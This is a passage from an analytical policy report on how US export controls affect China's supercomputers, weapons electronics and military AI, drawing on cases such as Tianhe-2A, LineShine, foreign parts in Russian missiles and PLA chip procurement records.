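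In February 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* imposed a licence requirement on the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and three national supercomputing centres. The bureau wrote that Tianhe-2 and the older Tianhe-1A "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities", but published no evidence. It promised to consider licence applications case by case. Tianhe-2 never received Intel's new accelerators.

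NUDT replaced them with its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000. HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A will use proprietary accelerator, boast 94 petaflops peak* (2017) cites an estimate by Dongarra, a co-founder of TOP500, that the chip took about two years to design and install. NUDT had hoped to finish in 2016, but the upgrade was only a quarter complete in September 2017. The Matrix-2000 performed about as well as the Intel accelerator that Washington had withheld. NUDT said that a Chinese factory had made the chip but would not disclose the manufacturing process.

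The upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, had a peak of 95 petaflops, up from 55, and used only slightly more electricity (Feldman, 2017, *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops*). It kept 35,584 of the older Intel processors, but the Matrix-2000s supplied 92 percent of the peak rate. The refusal therefore delayed one machine without making it much weaker than planned.

The refusal made the Matrix-2000 a necessity rather than an option, but it probably didn't start the Chinese chip project. NUDT's partners presented a design for Tianhe-2A with the Matrix-2000 at a conference in 2015, within months of the listing, and few teams could design an accelerator that quickly.

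### Sunway, Phytium and the 2021 listings

China kept its lead while NUDT worked on the replacement. Sunway TaihuLight, in Wuxi, took first place in June 2016 with 93 petaflops on Linpack, using processors designed in China. Its designers didn't publish the process node, but analysts usually put it at 28 nm, a mature node. The machine's main weakness was slow memory. On HPCG it reached 0.3 percent of its peak rate, compared with nearly 3 percent for Japan's Fugaku.

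The two successors were OceanLight, a Sunway machine, and NUDT's Tianhe-3. Outside estimates from 2021 put both above one exaflop, a year before the American machine Frontier became the first on the TOP500 list to reach that speed. Analysts estimate that OceanLight's processor was made with a 14 nm process, which does not require EUV machines. Tianhe-3's process is less clear. TOP500 never tested either machine, so their speeds are less certain than LineShine's.

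In April 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) added four more supercomputing centres and three chip designers, including the makers of the Sunway processors. This time the bureau set a presumption of refusal for export licences. It accused all seven of supporting China's armed forces, its military modernisation or its weapons of mass destruction programmes, but didn't specify which activities each had supported.

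The chip designer Phytium was more exposed than the Sunway designers because TSMC made its processors. TSMC reportedly stopped accepting new orders from Phytium within days. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the requirement for American approval to more of the goods that foreign factories made for Phytium. Losing its manufacturer hurt Phytium far more than losing a supplier of finished chips hurt NUDT, because NUDT could design replacement chips but Phytium could not build its own factory.

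### LineShine and the return to the Top500

Chinese machines topped eleven TOP500 lists between 2010 and 2017, according to Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026). In June 2020 China had 226 of the 500 listed machines, more than any other country. By November 2026 it had 18 and the United States had 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). China's count fell because older machines dropped off the list and Chinese centres stopped submitting new ones, not because Chinese capacity collapsed.

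Chinese institutions stopped submitting results to the TOP500 because they thought a high ranking would attract American sanctions. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* dates the change to around 2021, after Washington had put several supercomputing organisations on the Entity List. Chinese researchers told Dongarra that they weren't allowed to submit results. At a conference in June 2026, James Lin of Shanghai Jiao Tong University showed a slide that matched Chinese machines on the TOP500 with institutions on the Entity List. *ISC'26 recap* (Lockwood, 2026), an American supercomputing specialist's account of the conference, says the United States had in effect turned the ranking into a "hitlist". The listings therefore made Chinese supercomputing harder for outsiders to measure.

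LineShine's designers told Dongarra that they had built it without government funding and so felt free to submit it, but Lockwood heard that they still had to fight Chinese officials for permission. The designers also had less to lose than earlier builders, because the whole project took place under sanctions. The 2021 notice gives "Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center", the name of LineShine's builder, as an alias of a centre it listed, and work on the machine began only in 2023.

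LineShine is strong evidence that sanctions did not keep China from building a leading scientific supercomputer. It is weaker evidence of what Chinese factories can make, because nobody has published who made the LX2 or on what process. Tom's Hardware considers SMIC's 7 nm-class process the obvious candidate, but only by elimination. Lockwood thinks foreign factories may have done some of the manufacturing or assembly, and that the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could be an older type from CXMT. Given the doubts about Chinese HBM production, the memory may equally have come from a foreign stockpile.

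Experts who spoke to Reuters for *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) thought the result might show more about Beijing's wish for self-sufficiency than about its position in AI. Lockwood argues that the blacklisting forced China to develop its own supply chain, but TaihuLight's processors suggest that China would have built much of it anyway.

### How much of China's chip supply one machine takes

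LineShine contains 45,360 processors with two compute dies each, or about 91,000 dies. The size of the dies is unpublished. If they are as large as the 665 mm² dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C, and SMIC's process has 0.2 defects per square centimetre, each wafer yields 21 good dies and the machine needs about 4,300 wafers. That is two days of production for a company that processes 60,000 advanced wafers a month. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, the machine would need about 30,000 wafers, or two weeks of production.

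The machine's HBM adds up to about 1.5 million gigabytes, roughly the amount in 18,000 H100s. That demand is larger relative to Chinese supply, but still modest compared with the two million stacks that Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make in 2026. Even under a severe limit on chipmaking, China could make enough chips for an exascale machine every few years if the government gave it priority over phones and AI.

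### Power and cost

The table shows how much power machines built on older and newer nodes would need per exaflop of Linpack performance, and what that power would cost per year at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The first three rows use Dongarra's figures and the last two use TOP500's.

| Machine | Process of the main chips | Power per exaflop | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunway TaihuLight (China, 2016) | Reportedly 28 nm | 165 MW | $144 million |
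| Fugaku (Japan, 2020) | TSMC 7 nm | 68 MW | $60 million |
| Frontier (US, 2022) | TSMC 6 nm | 21 MW | $19 million |
| LineShine (China, 2026) | Unpublished | 19 MW | $17 million |
| El Capitan (US, 2024) | TSMC 5 nm | 16 MW | $14 million |

An exascale machine with TaihuLight's efficiency would need ten times as much power as El Capitan. It would be expensive, but a government could run it. From 7 nm onwards, chip design affects efficiency at least as much as the manufacturing process does. Frontier's 6 nm chips use a third as much power as Fugaku's 7 nm chips for the same work, although TSMC's 6 nm process is only a refinement of its 7 nm one. LineShine's efficiency is therefore plausible for a 7 nm-class chip.

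LineShine drew 42 MW during its Linpack run. If it were as efficient as El Capitan, it would have needed about 36 MW, saving roughly $5 million a year. This comparison uses a lower power figure for El Capitan than Dongarra, who lists that machine's own draw as 36 MW. His figure would make the two machines about equally efficient.

The purchase price is a bigger expense. El Capitan reportedly cost about $600 million, and Lockwood assumes LineShine cost hundreds of millions. Low yield could add a lot to that. If an advanced wafer costs $15,000, the compute dies for LineShine would cost about $65 million at the lower defect density and $450 million at the higher one. An older process with poor yield could therefore nearly double the price of such a machine. That would be a burden, but a small one for a nuclear power's defence budget.

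### What weapons designers simulate

Nuclear weapons are the hardest to simulate because nobody can closely observe the inside of one as it explodes. Designers use computer codes to calculate how conventional explosives compress the nuclear material, how neutrons multiply in it and how radiation carries energy through the rest of the weapon. These processes affect each other and take place in millionths of a second. The same codes help scientists judge whether an ageing warhead will still work.

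Engineers designing hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, need to know how air heats the surface and where smooth flow turns turbulent, because turbulence can multiply the heating. Wind tunnels reproduce these conditions only partly and often for less than a second. Engineers working on stealth calculate how radar waves scatter off an aircraft. They divide its surface into patches sized according to the radar wavelength, so doubling the frequency, which halves the wavelength, requires about four times as many patches. Materials scientists simulate how explosives, metals and heat shields behave under extreme pressure and temperature.

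LineShine's published uses are civilian, but some of the methods also apply to weapons. Dongarra describes a 10-billion-cell simulation of the flow around a complete aircraft and a 1.5-million-step study of turbulence near a wall. He reports no weapons work, and Lockwood met a foreign researcher who was already using the machine. Weapons institutes are more likely to use their own computers, about which much less is public.

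### Foreign technology in weapons institutes

Two newspaper investigations give a partial view of those institutes. In April 2021 Ellen Nakashima and Gerry Shih of the *Washington Post* reported that the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center, a military institute, was using a supercomputer with Phytium processors to simulate hypersonic flight. The United States added Phytium to its Entity List the next day. Phytium had designed the processors in China with American software, and TSMC had made them in Taiwan. The report, which critics of Chinese access to American chips often cite, therefore supports limits on manufacturing and design software more than limits on selling American chips.

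In January 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons, had bought Intel and Nvidia chips at least a dozen times in two and a half years. The academy had been on the Entity List since 1997. Many of the purchases were ordinary server and desktop chips that resellers in China offer openly. The newspaper also found at least 34 papers from the previous decade in which the academy's researchers mentioned using American chips. At least seven of these papers covered work that could help maintain nuclear weapons.

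The second investigation is good evidence that a listing alone doesn't keep mass-market chips from a weapons laboratory. Neither investigation showed how much the foreign chips improved a weapon, or whether a Chinese chip would have done as well. The academy's purchases were small enough that a ban on selling data-centre chips to China would have failed to stop many of them.

### What more computing power buys

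Countries designed nuclear weapons long before they had supercomputers in the modern sense. China tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1967. The United States finished developing its newest type of submarine warhead, the W88, in the late 1980s. The fastest computers at that time did two or three billion operations a second, and a single LX2 is more than 20,000 times as fast.

The October 2022 rule gave no figure for the compute that nuclear simulations need, but there is one from an American programme of the 1990s. After the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, its weapons laboratories set a target of 100 trillion operations a second for the first detailed three-dimensional simulations of a complete weapon. They reached it in 2005 with a machine called ASC Purple. China passed that level many years ago. One LineShine node, which has two processors, has a higher peak rate than ASC Purple,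 and about 90 nodes have as much memory.

More compute lets designers use smaller cells. Halving the width of the cells in a three-dimensional simulation gives eight times as many, and the computer usually also has to take steps half as long, so the work grows 16-fold:

compute ∝ (1 ÷ cell width)^4

A country with a tenth of the compute would therefore need cells about 1.8 times as wide (10^(1/4) ≈ 1.8) to finish in the same time. With a hundredth, they would be about 3.2 times as wide, so resolution falls much less than compute does. The wider cells could still blur a thin layer of turbulence or a small flaw in a warhead, and designers would have to rely more on approximations.

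Designers can also wait for results, because a weapons programme lasts ten years or more and doesn't have to release a new product every few months. A study that takes a month on the fastest machine takes ten months on one a tenth as fast. The delay becomes a problem when designers need hundreds of runs with slightly different inputs, for instance to find out how small manufacturing errors affect a warhead, but they can divide those runs among several older machines because the runs don't depend on one another.

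The case for limiting compute is strongest for weapons that China does not physically test. China has not exploded a nuclear device since 1996, so it has to check design changes with simulations and experiments that do not involve a nuclear explosion. Running more simulations at finer resolution could give its designers the confidence to field a warhead they would otherwise not trust. For hypersonic missiles, more compute would mostly save time and money, because China can still test them in flight.

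Computing power can't replace measurements, however. Designers adjust their codes until the results match real explosions, and China has data from only 45 tests, compared with more than 1,000 for the United States. More computing power allows a simulation to use a finer grid, but that doesn't correct a wrong assumption about how a material behaves, and with fewer tests Chinese designers have fewer chances to discover such an error. This weakens the argument some analysts might make that simulation is worth more to China because it has so few tests.

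China's nuclear build-up is also poor evidence that supercomputers have helped. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited a 2021 American intelligence assessment that China would at least double its stockpile within a decade. But building more warheads of a proven design takes nuclear material, factories and missiles, with very little additional simulation.

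## Chips inside missiles, drones and other weapons

Most chips inside a missile are types that Chinese factories already make in bulk, so a limit on advanced chipmaking hardly affects them. Drones that recognise targets on board are the best-documented exception, but even they use very little computing power by AI standards. Russia, which can make few modern chips of any kind, is the main test of whether a lack of chips weakens weapons. Western governments restricted its chip supplies in 2022, but it now builds far more missiles than it did then.

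### What the electronics do

A guided missile has to keep track of where it is and correct its course. Accelerometers and gyroscopes measure how it moves and turns, and a guidance processor adds up these measurements many times a second to work out its position. A radio receiver checks the result against signals from navigation satellites. Memory chips hold the route and, in some weapons, pictures of the terrain. Near the target, a seeker, usually a camera or a small radar, takes over. Other chips convert the sensors' signals into numbers and supply each part with the right voltage.

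Many weapons also carry field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. They suit a military customer that needs only a few thousand copies of a special circuit. ORF America's *The U.S. Defense Industry Still Faces a Chip Challenge* notes that a military aircraft can use hundreds of chips, including FPGAs.

Guidance takes little computing power. A program that runs a thousand times a second and does 10,000 operations each time needs 10 million operations a second, which desktop computers could manage in the mid-1990s. An H100 is rated at about 100 million times that speed. Accuracy depends much more on the sensors. If an accelerometer's reading is off by a thousandth of the Earth's gravity, the calculated position is wrong by about 440 metres after five minutes, and a faster processor would not reduce the error.

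### Why weapons use older nodes

The Potomac Institute, an American think tank, sorts the established chips that the US Department of Defense buys into three classes. State-of-the-art chips are 7 nm or below, "state-of-the-practice" chips are typically 28 to 45 nm, and legacy chips are older still or out of production. Fritze, a senior fellow at the institute, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *A Crisis in DoD's Trusted Foundry Program* that most military electronics are "mature by a few generations, or even legacy". According to ORF America, some important American weapons contain chips older than those in an 8-bit Nintendo console.

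Developing a chip costs more per unit for weapons than for consumer electronics because weapons are built in much smaller numbers. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) puts the cost of developing a chip for consumer electronics at up to a billion dollars. Apple shipped 225 million phones in 2022, when fewer than 1,000 F-35 fighters had ever been built, according to Aviation Week's *How Aerospace Can Improve Its Supply Of Semiconductors*. A billion-dollar development cost would add less than $5 to each of 225 million phones, but $100,000 to each of 10,000 missiles.

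Weapons also stay in service for decades. Engineers choose the chips years before the first delivery, and replacing one later can require retesting the whole weapon. The chips have to survive vibration, heat and cold that would ruin a phone. In satellites and nuclear missiles, they must also withstand radiation, which can flip stored bits. Manufacturers usually make these radiation-hardened chips on older processes that they understand well.

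Security rules have held the Pentagon back too. It long relied on a small group of factories approved under the Trusted Foundry programme. The National Academies found that if the Pentagon had wanted to make its own AI chips around 2018, those rules would have forced it to use a 90 nm process.

Chinese weapons probably follow the same pattern. Analysts told the South China Morning Post in 2022 that the Chinese armed forces used less advanced chips than civilian companies did, so the new American controls would have little immediate effect on arms production. The newspaper's *second-tier 'legacy chips' at forefront of battle for semiconductor supremacy* quotes the technology analyst Paul Triolo as saying that most basic military systems "use mature-node semiconductors". These are informed judgements rather than counts of the chips in use, because outsiders rarely get to take Chinese missiles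 apart.

### Foreign parts in Russian weapons

Russian weapons are much better documented, because Ukrainian specialists and foreign researchers examine the wreckage. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published the first large study, *Silicon Lifeline*, in August 2022. The Kyiv School of Economics followed with a study of drones (*174 Foreign Components Found in Russian Military Drones*, 2023) and a broader one in January 2024. Ukraine's military intelligence service keeps a public database, which listed more than 5,800 foreign components as of August 2026 (BlackSeaNews, *ГУР ідентифікувало вже понад 5,8 тисячі іноземних компонентів*, 2026).

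| Source | Date | Weapons examined | Foreign parts identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUSI | August 2022 | 27 systems, including cruise missiles and jamming equipment | At least 450 |
| Kyiv School of Economics | August 2023 | Drones, including the Shahed-136, Lancet and Orlan-10 | 174 |
| Kyiv School of Economics | January 2024 | Equipment destroyed or captured in Ukraine | Almost 2,800 |
| Ukrainian military intelligence | August 2026 | 202 systems | 5,816 |

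American companies made most of the parts on these lists. RUSI attributed 317 of the 450 parts on its list to them, according to Euromaidan Press' *Some 450 foreign-made microelectronic components identified in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine* (2022). Analog Devices and Texas Instruments supplied nearly a quarter of the Western parts (HeraldLIVE's *Russian weapons in Ukraine are powered by hundreds of Western parts*, 2022). In the January 2024 study, 72 percent of the parts were American and only 4 percent Chinese, according to Re: Russia's *Sanctions Review* (2024).

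Newer weapons still depend on foreign parts. Andrii Sybiha, Ukraine's foreign minister, said in November 2026 that an Iskander-M ballistic missile contains more than 147 of them, a jet-powered Geran-5 drone more than 115, and a Geran-4 more than 46.

The database has grown mainly because Ukraine has examined more weapons, so its growth doesn't show that Russia has become more dependent. The totals also count a simple voltage regulator the same as a guidance processor. Ukraine wants stricter sanctions, which gives it a reason to emphasise Western parts, but RUSI's independent study found much the same pattern.

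Many of the parts are ordinary, and RUSI's researchers found some types that are used in household goods such as microwave ovens and were not under export controls (RUSI's *Russian weapons in Ukraine powered by hundreds of Western parts*, 2022). But Gary Somerville, a co-author of *Silicon Lifeline*, said Russia did not appear able to reproduce many critical chips at the same sophistication and scale, including those for precision-guided weapons (RUSI's *Report Reveals Western Technology Guiding Russia's Weapons in Ukraine*, 2022).

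### Missile output, prices and Chinese substitutes

*Silicon Lifeline* concluded that the right policies could make the decline in Russia's military capability permanent. But the Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russian missile production rose from about 50 a month in 2022 to about 115 at the end of 2023, and attributed the increase to imported parts.

By October 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence estimated that Russia was making up to 65 Iskander-Ms, about 40 air-defence missiles converted to hit ground targets and 29 Kalibr cruise missiles a month, and was aiming for 80 Kh-101 cruise missiles a month (NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes*, 2026). Adding about 12 Onyx and Zircon missiles brings the total to roughly 225 a month, though the earlier totals may not cover the same types. Russia was also making about 10,000 drones a month,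 including unarmed decoys.

Ukrainian officials disagree about Russia's latest rate of ballistic missile production. In November the defence minister said that Russia produces one every five hours, or about 146 a month, while military intelligence estimated up to 110 a month (RBC-Ukraine's *One ballistic missile per five hours*, 2026).

Russia gets the parts through intermediaries. Western companies mostly have them made abroad, and distributors in China, Hong Kong and Turkey resell them (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*, 2024). According to *US tech found in Russian ballistic missiles* (Livingstone, 2026), these intermediaries can be replaced almost as quickly as governments can sanction them. The Kyiv School of Economics found that Russia's imports of critical battlefield components had fallen by only 10 percent (cited in Foreign Policy,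 *Russia's War Machine Runs on Western Parts*).

The quantity Russia bought probably fell by more than its spending, because sellers charge Russia extra. Economists at the Bank of Finland estimated in 2025 that China's prices for export-controlled goods sold to Russia had risen by 87 percent since 2021, compared with 9 percent for other buyers. If prices rise by half and spending falls by a tenth, the buyer gets 40 percent fewer goods. But a missile maker can afford the higher prices. If the 147 foreign parts in an Iskander cost $50 each on average, an 87 percent increase would add about $6,400 to a missile that costs well over a million dollars.

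The volumes are small as well. Russia makes about 4,000 jet-powered drones a month, mostly Geran-4s and Geran-5s. Each contains 46 to 115 foreign parts, so Russia needs 184,000 to 460,000 of them a month. The chip industry sells roughly a trillion semiconductor devices a year, so even the higher figure, about 5.5 million parts a year, is equivalent to about one device in 180,000.

Chinese parts have replaced some Western ones, mainly in drones. The Geran-4, for example, has a Chinese camera. There has been less substitution in ballistic missiles, where the United States is still the leading source of parts. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, says this is because the missiles have higher quality requirements.

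Russia sometimes still relies on Western technology even when it buys from China. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukrainian intelligence says Russia's missile makers use gear from seven countries*, reports that 17 of 30 foreign items identified at Russian arms plants came from outside China. Some of the Chinese machines there contained European, Japanese and Taiwanese parts.

### Denying old chips and limiting new ones

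The Russian case is good evidence that a government can rarely keep cheap, common chips from a determined buyer that needs them in modest numbers. The restrictions may still have had some effect, since Russia moved to a war economy after 2022 and might have built even more missiles with free access to parts. Ukrainian intelligence also reports that Russia has suspended production of the Kinzhal missile because it is inaccurate, and that some Kh-101 missiles fail to separate cleanly from the bomber. But it doesn't attribute either problem to a lack of chips, and the separation problem seems mechanical.

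Russia's case is a poor test of limits on advanced manufacturing because Russia lacks mature chips and cannot make them, while China makes them in bulk and supplies them to others. The United States worries about its own dependence on these Chinese chips, and in 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security surveyed American companies to find out how much critical industries and government suppliers rely on them (*Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*).

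Russia's success in getting missile parts is also weak evidence of how easily a country could smuggle AI chips. The foreign chips for an Iskander would fit in a small box, while a large training run needs tens of thousands of expensive accelerators, plus buildings and electricity, which are far harder to hide.

### A drone that chose its own target

On 6 July 2026, Russian operators sent a Molniya drone towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Its onboard software chose the exact object to hit, probably propane tanks, without an operator's confirmation. The drone struck an apartment building on the way and exploded near people sheltering below, killing three. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians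 in Ukraine*.

The drone carried a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that the company described as a low-cost model for civilian robots and machine vision (Izvestia Ukraine's *Американські мікрокомп'ютери Nvidia виявлено в уламках збитих російських дронів*, 2026). Samsung makes the computer's main chip on an 8 nm process (Ditty's Nvidia presentation *NVIDIA Orin System-on-Chip*, 2022). This process is more advanced than those used for most weapon electronics, but about a generation behind those used for the best data-centre chips of 2022.

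A camera on the weapon takes a picture, and a small neural network marks the objects in it and gives each a category, such as "fuel tank", and a confidence level. The software picks an object that is on its list of targets and steers towards it, repeating the process many times a second. The module in the Molniya wasn't encrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could see its list of categories and the terrain pictures it used to navigate.

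The half-dozen or so drones in the group sent out no radio signals, which gave the attacker an advantage because Ukrainian forces had no control link to jam or trace. In simpler "last-mile" systems, an operator picks the target and the software only keeps the drone pointed at it.

Ukrainian specialists have found the same computer in other Russian weapons. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) lists the V2U attack drone, which carries it inside a Chinese minicomputer, and a version of the Shahed-136 with a camera. The specialists also found the computer in the S-71 Monochrome cruise missile, but Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (2026) concludes only that its presence "may indicate" the use of AI.

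The chips in these weapons have a tiny fraction of a data centre's computing power. NVIDIA rates its Jetson Orin modules at 34 to 275 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the fastest has a total processing performance (TPP) of at most 2,200, a seventh of an H100's. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims*, points out that export controls cover AI accelerators but not hardware for running AI models locally. An intermediary outside Russia can therefore buy a Jetson much more easily than an H100.

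Even the slowest Orin is faster than basic recognition requires. A small recognition network needs about 10 billion operations per picture, so processing 30 pictures a second takes 0.3 trillion operations a second, about 1 percent of the slowest module's rating. Nvidia's original Jetson Nano, from 2019, has a 20 nm chip that can do almost half a trillion 16-bit operations a second, so in theory it could also run such a network. A chip made on a newer node can run larger networks and process sharper pictures on the same battery, which could help a drone tell a real vehicle from a decoy.

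An AI model that guides a weapon does not need a frontier training run. *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Downing, 2026) reports on a Swedish drone that finds and attacks targets without outside communication, using a small AI model on one of the cheapest Orin modules.

China could probably make enough chips of this class itself. SMIC's 7 nm process is more advanced than the one Samsung uses for Orin. If a comparable chip needed a 400 mm² die, and SMIC got 64 working chips from each wafer, equipping 4,000 drones a month would take 63 wafers. That is about 0.1 percent of the 60,000 advanced wafers a month that Patel and colleagues expected from SMIC in 2026. Even a much tighter limit on manufacturing would leave enough chips for the drones if the government gave them priority.

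### Radar, electronic warfare and satellites

Advanced radars have a stronger need for fast chips. A modern radar steers its beam by combining signals from many small antennas. A radar with 1,000 antennas that takes 100 million samples a second from each and does 100 operations on every sample must sustain 10 trillion operations a second. Chips made on an older node can do this in larger numbers, but they use more electricity and need more cooling, both of which a warship can supply far more easily than a fighter or a missile can.

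Electronic warfare equipment, which detects and jams enemy signals, has to identify an unfamiliar signal and respond within a fraction of a second, so it can't send the work to a distant data centre. Satellites have little electrical power and limited time to send data to the ground. A faster chip on board can pick out the useful images before transmission, if it can withstand the radiation in space.

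But the performance of these systems depends only partly on process nodes. The circuits that send and receive powerful radio signals use compound semiconductors, such as gallium nitride, instead of ordinary silicon. According to the National Academies, manufacturers make them on 150 mm wafers, with materials and methods developed for military needs. A country doesn't need EUV machines to produce these circuits.

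The National Academies also found that this specialised hardware makes up a shrinking share of military electronics as more functions become digital. They conclude that the Pentagon need not be the first to use each new node but must not fall years behind. Chip companies see a market there, and Intel's *Systems Foundry for the AI Era* promotes the company's advanced 18A-P process for military equipment with tight limits on size, weight and power. That paper is advertising, however, and there is little public evidence that radars or jammers already in service use such chips. If these chips become common, Chinese designers limited to 7 nm-class chips would have to accept heavier equipment, shorter range or less processing in aircraft and missiles, even though they could get as many of those chips as they needed.

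## Military use of AI and the Chinese army's search for chips

Armed forces also run AI in data centres, where they can use much larger models than a missile or drone can carry. Most known uses need between one and a few thousand chips, which China could supply even during a severe shortage. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, depends more on how good its models are, and it gets many of them from civilian companies. Limits on chips are therefore more likely to weaken the PLA by slowing those companies than by blocking its own purchases.

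### Uses that need a data centre

In *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They work at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington.

Many of the requests are for software that finds and tracks things. The PLA wanted to pick out ships in satellite and radar pictures, recognise submarines by their sound and combine weak signals from several sensors. Searching pictures takes little computing power, and the satellites that take them are much harder to get than a chip that can search them. Suppose the PLA photographs 10 million square kilometres of sea once a day, at one square metre per pixel. At 10 billion operations for each picture of 640 by 640 pixels, a small recognition network on one H100 at 20 percent utilisation could search the whole area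 in about 20 minutes. A network ten times as large would take less than four hours.

Other requests were for decision-support systems, which gather reports from many sources, display them on a map and suggest what to do. Probasco and colleagues think these appeal to the PLA partly because its leaders distrust their own officers' judgement. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The American procedure for attacking a target has six steps, and most of the PLA's targeting requests covered only the first three: finding a target, locating and identifying it, and tracking it.

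Software can play both sides of a war game thousands of times to compare plans, and reinforcement learning can improve its play. As with repeated weapons simulations, a planner can spread the games over many slower chips. More computing power lets the planner test more plans, but the results still depend on how accurate the game's assumptions are about missile range and enemy reactions.

Cyber operations can use more computing power than other military uses of AI, because an attacker can try many targets at once. If an AI agent with a model the size of DeepSeek's R1 processes 100 million tokens in each attempt to break into a network, a thousand attempts a day would need about 430 H100s at 20 percent utilisation, and ten thousand would need about 4,300.

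### Chips needed to run an open-weight model

Training DeepSeek-V3, the model behind R1, took 2.8 million chip-hours. Sixteen H100s would need about 20 years to do the same work. But an army can download the finished model and needs only enough chips to run it.

The chips must have enough memory to hold the model:

memory for parameters = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and H100s usually come in servers of eight.

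| Model | Parameters | Bytes per parameter | Memory | H100s to hold it | Servers of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 2 | 64 GB | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 70 billion | 2 | 140 GB | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 1 | 671 GB | 9 | 2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | 0.5 | 500 GB | 7 | 1 |

These are minimums, because the chips also need memory for the text they are processing. Huawei's Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes, so a single server with eight of these chips could hold any of these models.

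The number of chips needed also depends on the number of users. Suppose 10,000 officers each use 100,000 tokens in an eight-hour working day. At 20 percent utilisation, R1 would need about 13 H100s to serve them, so the 16 in two servers would be enough. Serving all of the PLA's roughly two million members at the same rate would take about 2,600 H100s, or 0.3 percent of the compute that Epoch AI expects from Huawei's 2026 production.

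The real number could be several times higher. Agents working through long tasks use far more tokens than people asking questions. Military networks are also often kept separate for security, so they can't share idle chips. If the PLA ran R1 on 500 separate networks, it would need 8,000 H100s, even if most of them were lightly used. That would still be less than 1 percent of Huawei's output.

An army may also want to adapt a model to its own documents. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on another 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could perform in under two hours at 40 percent utilisation.

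### CSET's evidence from PLA requests

Probasco and colleagues selected the 9,000 requests with keywords and a language model, then checked many of the translations and details by hand. Their broad definition of AI included data collection and some factory equipment. They couldn't see classified purchases, and they left requests for chips to later work. They also withheld references to individual documents, which are no longer online, so other researchers can't easily check their interpretations.

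Most of the budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months away, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting. The study by Probasco and colleagues is good evidence that the PLA is trying AI in almost every part of its work, but they don't know which of the resulting systems worked or entered service.

Two of the three researchers turned to chips in April 2026. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, argue that American computing power helps the PLA in two ways: the PLA buys American chips, and it uses Chinese models that companies trained on American chips. They found hundreds of requests for advanced American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, including these:

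- In May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested sixteen H100s to model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors, using DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B.
- In July 2025 the PLA requested a server with H20s for a simulation system.
- In July 2024 a PLA unit sought 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100s or A100s.

These are small requests. Three H100s could hold both of the laboratory's models, so it probably wanted the rest to adapt the models or run separate calculations. Ten million core-hours equal about 1,100 processor cores running for a year, which roughly ten modern servers could provide.

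### WireScreen's count of requests by chip

WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarises a study of more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. WireScreen, which sells information about Chinese companies, found more than 540 records that name a particular accelerator.

| Nvidia chip | Records | American rule for sales to China |
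|---|---|---|
| A100 | 177 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| A800 | 70 | Restricted since October 2023 |
| H100 | 58 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 | 17 | Restricted since October 2023 |

The table counts records, and one record can cover a single chip or a whole cluster. It also combines requests from before and after each restriction, so the 177 records for the A100 don't represent 177 attempts to evade the rules.

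The buyers came from most branches of the PLA. The largest buyer was the Cyberspace Force, which handles cyber warfare and electronic reconnaissance, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). In January 2024 one of its units sought four servers with A100s that could run hashcat, a program that guesses passwords. More chips help only modestly, because each extra character in a random password multiplies the number of possibilities by up to 95, so a tenfold increase in chips makes up for about half a character.

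In the largest contract WireScreen documented, NUDT, the military university that developed Tianhe-2, awarded the distributor Digital China about $55 million for a cluster of 474 computers. Even if every computer had eight accelerators, the cluster would have fewer than 4,000.

WireScreen traced 374 suppliers, from large public companies to one-person firms that existed only to bid for a single blacklisted buyer. Military units often asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands such as Sugon or Inspur, which made the purchases look domestic. The PLA's logistics force also signed a rental agreement with a Chinese computing company worth 20 million yuan ($2.8 million). The November 2026 American rule on renting does little about such deals, because the chips are already in China and nothing crosses a border.

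### What tenders cannot show

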